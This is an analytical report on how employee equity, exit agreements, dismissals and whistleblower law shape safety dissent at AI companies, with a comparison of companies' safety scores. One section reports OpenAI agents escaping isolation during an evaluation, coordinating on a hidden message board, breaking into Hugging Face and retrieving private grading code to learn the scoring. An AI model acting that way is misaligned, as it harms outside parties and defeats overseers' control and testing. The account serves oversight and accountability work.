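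OpenAI's managers probably had bold projects in mind when they ended the vesting cliff, but the change also protects a new employee who objects to such a project. Suppose she has a $6 million grant that vests monthly over four years, and the company fires her after 11 months. She would lose the whole grant under a 12-month cliff, but without the cliff she keeps about $1.4 million. The change helps her only a little, because she still loses the other $4.6 million.

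Vested shares are worth more to an employee if she can sell them. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported an estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares over five years. OpenAI had completed at least eight sales, which paid its employees more than $9 billion, and was planning another. Most of that money came from a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025. Anthropic held its first buyback in May 2025 and arranged another sale in early 2026.

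Employees can owe tax on their shares before they can sell any, which makes them more dependent on the next tender offer.

### The exit agreements at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take back equity that its employees had already earned. When people left, it asked them to sign a release promising never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. If they refused to sign within 60 days, the company's documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which would have left them with equity they could not sell.

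The secrecy made the promise to stay silent more powerful. If an employee left and said nothing, people might assume that she had seen nothing alarming. They would think differently if they knew she could lose $2 million by speaking, but the agreement stopped her from telling them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, and he expected to lose it. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit agreements in Vox that May, a few days after two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

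Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity. OpenAI promised not to use this power. It released most former employees from their agreements not to criticise the company, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

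OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but this is weak evidence that the agreements did no harm. People who believe a threat often comply with it, so the company may never have needed to carry it out. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign shows that the risk of losing equity did not silence everyone, but nobody knows how many of the people who signed would otherwise have criticised OpenAI.

Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that there was also a "chilling effect" on current OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what researchers could publish. These restrictions could have affected even employees who owned no shares.

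Leike criticised OpenAI when he left, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman defended their record, replying that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public. Kokotajlo was among them, and several others signed anonymously. VentureBeat printed the letter in full. The signatories asked AI companies to make four promises:

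- Companies would not forbid staff to criticise them over risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

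Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's response that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. Those channels lead to the company's own managers and directors, but the signatories also wanted to be able to raise concerns with someone outside the company.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. This is fair, since readers could not judge whether the concerns were serious. But the signatories' main complaint was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details, so one would also expect a vague letter if they were right.

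One of them, Jacob Hilton, gave OpenAI credit for withdrawing the exit agreements. But he warned that employees might still fear that the company would fire them and sue for damages, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

That summer, Senator Schatz's office published a letter noting that OpenAI required its suppliers to give whistleblowers a way to report concerns without reprisals, and asking whether OpenAI did the same. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Altman in a letter for details of the company's whistleblower protections, to help them decide whether the federal government needed to intervene.

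### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told *Scoop* that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation (Mills, 2026). In his public post, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

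The waiting period probably cost Coxon only a small part of his grant. If the grant was worth $4 million and vested over four years, he would have received $500,000 by staying another two months. He would have lost the other $3.5 million even if he had resigned then. But $500,000 is still a large sum to give up to leave two months earlier, and it makes his sincerity hard to doubt.

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. This could have given him a financial reason to criticise Anthropic, a rival, but a warning that AI could kill everyone is unlikely to help OpenAI's share price. He may also have found it easier to give up his Anthropic shares because he had shares in OpenAI.

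Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that competition would lead to corner-cutting in future. His resignation is therefore better evidence that people will give up money over concerns about the general direction of AI than that they will report a failed test.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He was still an employee, and Anthropic published its listing documents seven weeks later. He presumably had a lot of money in the company and could have lost by speaking out. His seniority may have protected him, because dismissing the head of alignment science for agreeing that AI is dangerous would have embarrassed a company that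 promotes itself as careful.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the following month. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He recommended the methods of nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup are meant to stop one mistake from causing a disaster.

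OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can improve its safeguards and still move too fast for them.

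Some readers were more interested in Robinson's money. Ifanr, a Chinese technology site, quoted one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. On an ordinary four-year schedule, about seven-eighths of Robinson's first grant would have vested by the time he left. Mills made a similar point about researchers who had resigned from Google and elsewhere and presumably had vested shares.

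The suggested disclosure rule is a good one, but a warning is no less likely to be true because the person giving it has vested shares. If anything, a former employee who still owns shares loses money when people take the warning seriously. The timing matters because if people wait until their shares vest before speaking, the public hears about problems months or years late, perhaps after the product has launched.

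### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the attack independently.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of breaking its rules on sensitive information. In a joint letter on October 8, the researchers denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reported their individual accounts.

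| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it |
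| Mikita Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor | He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect that information, since it could help somebody steal a model.

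There isn't enough public evidence to decide who is right. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a rule while raising a real concern. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treats employees who handle information the same way but have not criticised its safety work. If it usually only warns them, the dismissals would look like punishment for dissent.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, thought the company had disclosed too little, according to Ifanr. He accepted that safety researchers cannot have unlimited freedom to share technical secrets, but wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

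A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In his account, which Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and had also annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

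These cases can discourage staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal. In Reason's just culture, people know which acts will be punished, but the three say one of them lost his job for talking to an organisation he was supposed to talk to, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what he did wrong. An employee with unvested shares who now thinks such work could get her fired might answer an outside tester's questions more briefly.

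### Whether cashing out makes people bolder

Employees who have already sold a lot of shares can better afford to lose the rest. Suppose two engineers each have $2 million of unvested shares. One has $200,000 in savings, so losing the shares would cost her about 90% of her wealth. The other has $10 million from shares she has already sold, so she would lose about 17%. If they are otherwise alike, the second should be more willing to object. The tender offers of 2025 and 2026 may therefore have made some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic more independent of their employers.

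Cashing out could also weaken an employee's motive to prevent an accident, because she has less money left in the company. An employee who has made $10 million may prefer to retire quietly rather than argue publicly with her former friends. Experiments on vesting partly support the optimistic view, since people at private companies were more willing to report problems when their stock vested sooner. But none of those experiments involved people who had already become rich.

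The largest public statement by AI staff suggests that equity does not stop them from speaking out about AI in general. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them must have owned shares that could fall in value if governments slowed the industry.

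Signing that letter was much less risky than reporting a problem at one company. A manager would find it hard to punish hundreds of people for signing it. The signatories were also asking for measures that would apply to rivals, so their own employer would not necessarily fall behind. An engineer who reports that her company skipped a test may be the only person making the accusation, and it affects only her company.

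The 2023 letter demanding Altman's return is also a reminder that collective action by staff does not always favour caution.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On October 8, 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. An employee who resigns stops contributing her skill to a company she considers dangerous. Her resignation can also be a more credible warning than anything she could write as an employee, particularly if she gives up money by leaving.

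An essay in Lawfare about the departures of 2024 argued for staying at a leading developer, because employees there can do useful safety research and will be among the first to know if a dangerous system arrives. The essay concluded that it is alarming when people who take the danger seriously give up such a position, because their departure suggests that they no longer think they can do any good inside the company.

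Resignations can also change what the remaining staff are willing to do. If ten people on a team of 50 would challenge a rushed test and six of them resign, the other four will find it harder to object together. The company may replace the six with people more comfortable with its pace. An employee who resigned from Anthropic would presumably lose the vote that Mowshowitz thinks could help decide a dispute with the trust.

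But staying helps only if the employee uses her position to raise concerns. She could tell herself for years that she will speak up when something truly dangerous happens, while her shares vest and each launch seems only slightly riskier than the last. This is the organisational drift Mandis described at Goldman, and her shares give her a personal financial reason to go along with it. She could guard against it by writing down in advance what would make her resign and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

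Whether to stay or leave probably depends more on the job than on any general rule. Someone who runs dangerous-capability tests and can delay a launch gives up far more influence by leaving than someone who makes models more capable and has no say over safety.

### What the law protects

US companies can usually dismiss an employee for almost any reason that a statute or contract does not forbid. California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a problem internally. It generally does not protect those who go to the press or a private organisation, as the lawyer Charlie Bullock explained in a post that Nolan quoted. Based on the facts known in early October, he thought that no law protected the OpenAI researchers if they had shared information with an outside safety group, and that the law probably should not protect such sharing.

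California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, added whistleblower protection for some staff at frontier model developers. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
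|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| EU whistleblower rules, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders, former staff and others who learned of the breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases, such as imminent danger |
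| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or a manager |

Older whistleblower laws often don't cover reports about a dangerous launch that breaks no law. Under SB 53, an employee can report a catastrophic risk even if her company is following every rule. But the law defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An engineer who thinks a model needs another month of testing may find it hard to show that the danger is that large and specific.

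The law also covers a narrow group of people. A safety tester is protected, but a software engineer who comes across the same failed test while doing other work may not be. She might still be protected under California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give anyone who reports a problem monthly updates. The updates could help with one of the obstacles Reason identified, the suspicion that management will do nothing.

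If a covered employee sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have punished her anyway. This would matter in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissals, because the company would have to produce its evidence in court instead of announcing that it had found violations.

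But METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it about a danger would not count as a protected report under SB 53. If companies and governments want outside evaluators to find hazards, employees need to know that they will not lose their jobs for answering the evaluators' questions. A company could promise this in its contract with the evaluator and list the few kinds of information that staff must not share, such as the location of model files.

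The European rules go furthest because they can protect people who speak publicly. They will probably protect relatively few of the people who build the most advanced models, since most of those people work in the United States.

None of these laws removes the financial risk completely. A lawsuit can take years, during which a dismissed employee may lose the chance to sell shares at a good price. If a court awards her lost salary but not the shares that would have vested, the award may leave out most of her pay. Grassley's bill would provide double back pay and further compensation, and would stop employers from making staff sign away these rights.

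### The people who stay silent

The public cases are a biased sample because they consist almost entirely of people who spoke out. They omit employees who noticed a hazard but kept quiet to protect their shares. The fact that many critics were rich or owned shares is therefore easy to misinterpret.

Equity could discourage employees from speaking out even if most critics own a lot of shares. Suppose 1,000 employees at a company have seen something that worries them. Of the 900 with large shareholdings, 2% speak out, or 18 people. Of the 100 with small shareholdings, 10% speak out, or ten people. Employees with large shareholdings are only a fifth as likely to speak out, but outsiders might miss this because 18 of the 28 critics are in that group.

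The bias can also make companies look worse than they are. If an engineer reports a fault and her manager fixes it the same afternoon, the press doesn't cover it. Most employees who say nothing in public may have raised their concerns successfully inside the company, or may not have any. Journalists cover OpenAI and Anthropic so heavily that the number of known cases at each company is a poor guide to which has more dissent.

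An anonymous survey of current employees would reach some of the people missing from the public cases. Researchers could ask whether employees had noticed a safety problem in the past year, whether they had reported it and what happened next. They could then compare the answers of people with different amounts of unvested stock, although the comparison would be imperfect because senior staff tend to have more shares and see more problems. An outside organisation would have to run the survey, since an employee who is afraid to report a failed test is unlikely to admit that to her employer.

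## Safety conduct compared across AI companies with different owners

Without a staff survey, outsiders have to judge AI companies by what the companies publish and what evaluators find. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body whose job is to protect the company's mission. If such a body makes a company safer, these two should behave better than Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba, which have none.

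At least four kinds of conduct are comparable across companies:

- whether a company has published a policy on catastrophic risks, and whether it later weakened it
- whether it has delayed or restricted a model it could have sold
- how much outside evaluators may see and publish
- whether it discloses its own incidents

These measures can mislead. For example, a company that never promised to pause cannot break the promise.

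### Three companies without a guardian

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Time later reported that Google had also promised never to use their technology for military purposes. The founders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a nonprofit-style legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal, and merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab in 2023. The founders had sold their control rights along with the company, so they could only persuade Google or threaten to leave.

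xAI started with a legal commitment and gave it up. Elon Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation, a month later. It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI still described itself to a court as a benefit corporation a year later, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. SpaceX then bought it in February 2026, in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion. A public-benefit commitment offers little protection if the people in control can remove it by amending the charter.

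Mark Zuckerberg has controlled most of Meta's shareholder votes since before the company went public in 2012, and proposals to give every share one vote have repeatedly failed. This control lets him accept a costly delay without fear of dismissal, but it also means that nobody can force him to.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence gathered up to June 3 on 37 indicators. The experts could weight the indicators in each domain as they liked. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

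The December 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). One indicator in the index's governance domain, "Company Structure & Mandate", measures whether a company's legal form puts safety ahead of profit, so using the overall score to test whether structure affects conduct would be partly circular. The last two columns of the table therefore show the average of the published letter grades, converted to numbers, first with the governance domain and then without it.

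| Developer | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | July letter grades, all six domains | July letter grades, without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

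Leaving out governance does not change the order of the six companies. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.60 to 0.46, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12. The comparison is still somewhat circular, because the domain on safety frameworks also covers who has authority over risky decisions. In that domain, reviewers criticised Meta for giving its board no power over releases.

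A bigger problem is that the index largely measures disclosure. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the first five places, with Z.ai, a Chinese developer, in fifth. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also supplies evidence that earns marks. xAI did not answer in 2026, for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

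### Promises, releases and contracts

The clearest result in the index is that four companies with very different owners have all weakened or dropped the same safety pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios saw the retreat as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

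The table summarises the reviewers' findings on the six companies' risk policies. It also gives the institute's ratings of the companies' whistleblowing policies, based on 29 features such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation.

| Developer | Published risk policy | Earlier pledge to pause | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, the most detailed | Now only a promise to consider pausing, depending on rivals | 5.7 |
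| OpenAI | Yes, but leaders can override the internal safety advisers | Requirements may change if rivals behave differently | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, but it is unclear who can stop a release | Effectively dropped | 5.6 |
| Meta | Yes, but some danger thresholds are secret | Weakened | 4.7 |
| xAI | Yes, but its thresholds do not bind | None mentioned | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | No | None mentioned | 0.5 |

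Neither Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust nor OpenAI's nonprofit parent prevented the retreat. Anthropic's trustees may have agreed with the change. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry, presumably because rivals could cite it as a precedent.

Google's whistleblowing policy scored about as well as Anthropic's, so a company apparently does not need a mission guardian to write a decent policy. But reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

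What Anthropic has refused to sell is better evidence of restraint. In early 2026 it rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Such a costly refusal counts as mission retention. xAI, by contrast, offered to supply the military "without ideological constraints". But Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had abandoned an earlier ban on military work. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its model and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model.

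Anthropic also restricted access to its Mythos model, which in April 2026 found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and could write working attacks, some for less than $50. It did not release Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public until June. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Any company might hesitate to sell a cheap hacking tool, since it could face lawsuits or a government ban, so the Mythos case is weaker evidence about the effects of ownership than the Pentagon contract.

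### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the same month that the index named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, were communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code.

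OpenAI's response was fairly open at first. It asked METR to investigate and called the attack a "warning shot". It also disclosed separate incidents, found by two outside testing partners, in which its models had reached the public internet during security tests. Disclosing those incidents is better evidence of candour than disclosing the attack, since OpenAI could hardly have kept a break-in at another company secret. But it later dismissed two employees who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, for reasons they dispute.

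The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but this accident happened during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. (Apollo tests whether AI models deceive their developers.) The index had identified the same gap. OpenAI had told the institute that outsiders finished their testing only after a period of broad internal use.

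One accident does not show that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals. A company that runs more tests of hacking ability has more chances for one to go wrong, and nobody has published how many each company runs.

### What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

Anthropic's reporting also had a serious flaw. In November 2026 METR concluded that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended listing document that it had met its safety policy's threshold for such acceleration. It based this judgment mainly on what it expected from future models.

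It is not clear that money caused the understatement. A company about to sell shares could have a reason to exaggerate its progress, since investors might welcome faster progress. But admitting to faster progress can also bring stricter safeguards and more attention from regulators. The understatement in the August report may also have been a mistake, because the pace of progress is hard to measure.

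Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the data that exposed the problem. But it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important point.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can examine its models during training. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

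OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators are substantial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

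However, this is less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that they would not have employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test, but OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

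By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo could say this because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work.

Companies have also controlled what evaluators could publish in cases other than this pilot. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* likewise decided which of their private information METR could disclose. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has some of the same reasons to be agreeable as an auditor that depends on a client for fees.

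Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, so a rival's promise apparently influenced OpenAI more directly than its own nonprofit parent did. Competition can evidently raise standards as well as lower them, at least for promises that customers and governments notice, though keeping those promises costs companies more than making them.

### Other explanations for the differences

The founders' beliefs could explain both a company's structure and its conduct. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully. That aim probably led them to create the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and they would probably have tested their models thoroughly without it. DeepMind helps to separate the two explanations because its founders wanted an independent oversight body and did not get one. Its score is close to OpenAI's and far above Meta's, which suggests that the founders' outlook, or the staff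 they attracted, matters more than having such a body. But DeepMind's score may also reflect Google's wealth and its long experience of managing security and legal risks.

xAI is a problem for this explanation. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for years and supported SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California, yet reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company. A founder's stated fears are clearly not enough.

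Differences in safety conduct may also reflect who chooses to work at each company. A researcher who worries about catastrophic risk is more likely to apply to Anthropic than to xAI, and once there she will push for more testing. If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helped to recruit her, as it may have, then the company's structure affects safety indirectly. This effect could reverse if researchers like her resign.

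The companies also have different customers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may refuse to buy a model that leaks their data or behaves erratically. Meta and xAI reach much of their audience through social networks, where an entertaining but badly controlled chatbot can still attract users. These differences do not necessarily make Anthropic more careful about accidents that would mainly hurt people other than its customers.

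Regulation could make companies with different owners look alike. The institute noted that five companies published or expanded their risk policies as American and European deadlines approached. Alibaba has published none, but Chinese law relies more on government filings and security assessments than on voluntary policies. Regulation does not explain everything, since the French company Mistral came last in the index even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules.

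Competition is the best explanation for the weakened promises to pause, because it affects all four companies. According to the reviewers, the revised policies let developers apply their rules less strictly if competitors do not follow similar ones. As in the earlier worked example, the risk that a rival will release first can outweigh the effect of liability, a profit cap or nonprofit control. Companies facing that pressure could behave similarly even if their structures would otherwise lead them to act differently.

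In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other companies stopping too, including in China, under terms that everyone could verify. In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing for all frontier developers.

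These calls are good evidence that the leaders doubt one company's restraint would achieve much, but weaker evidence that they would pause if their conditions were met. A chief executive who never intended to stop could make the same conditional promise, because it commits the company to nothing until rivals agree. Common rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that a company can sometimes accept losing business to a rival.

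### What can be inferred from six companies

If the six companies were ranked at random, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the first two places one time in 15. That is suggestive, but another grouping fits the scores at least as well. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all began as independent laboratories whose founders took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. They would take the first three places by chance one time in 20, and the gap between third and fourth place (0.69) is much larger than the gap between second and third (0.27). However, it is easy to find a grouping that fits after seeing the scores, and this one fits only if xAI is left out.

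Google DeepMind has no mission guardian but scores about as well as OpenAI on this index, so a company does not need one to reach that score. Anthropic and OpenAI both have one and still weakened their pledges, so a guardian does not guarantee that a company will keep its promises when doing so is difficult. But six companies are too few to show how much safer a guardian makes a company on average, or whether it makes any difference.

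Changes within a company are somewhat more informative than differences between companies, because a company's founders and products usually stay much the same. Meta's score rose by 0.22 between the two editions while Zuckerberg remained in control. Reviewers linked its greater interest in the risks of advanced AI to a change in its AI leadership. xAI's score fell by 0.52 in the period when SpaceX bought it, but xAI also stopped answering the survey, and the institute added two indicators on real-world harm and military use. OpenAI's score barely changed in the first months after its restructuring.

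Anthropic's stock market listing offers a better test, since the July scores provide a baseline and OpenAI expects to stay private until 2027. Comparing any change in Anthropic's score with changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help separate the effect of the listing from industry-wide trends. But with so few companies, a difference could easily come from one bad incident or a change of reviewers.

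Records of particular decisions would be more useful than further scores. If Anthropic's directors or OpenAI's safety committee delayed a launch that executives wanted, the minutes could show who objected, what evidence they had and whether they needed their formal powers to delay it.
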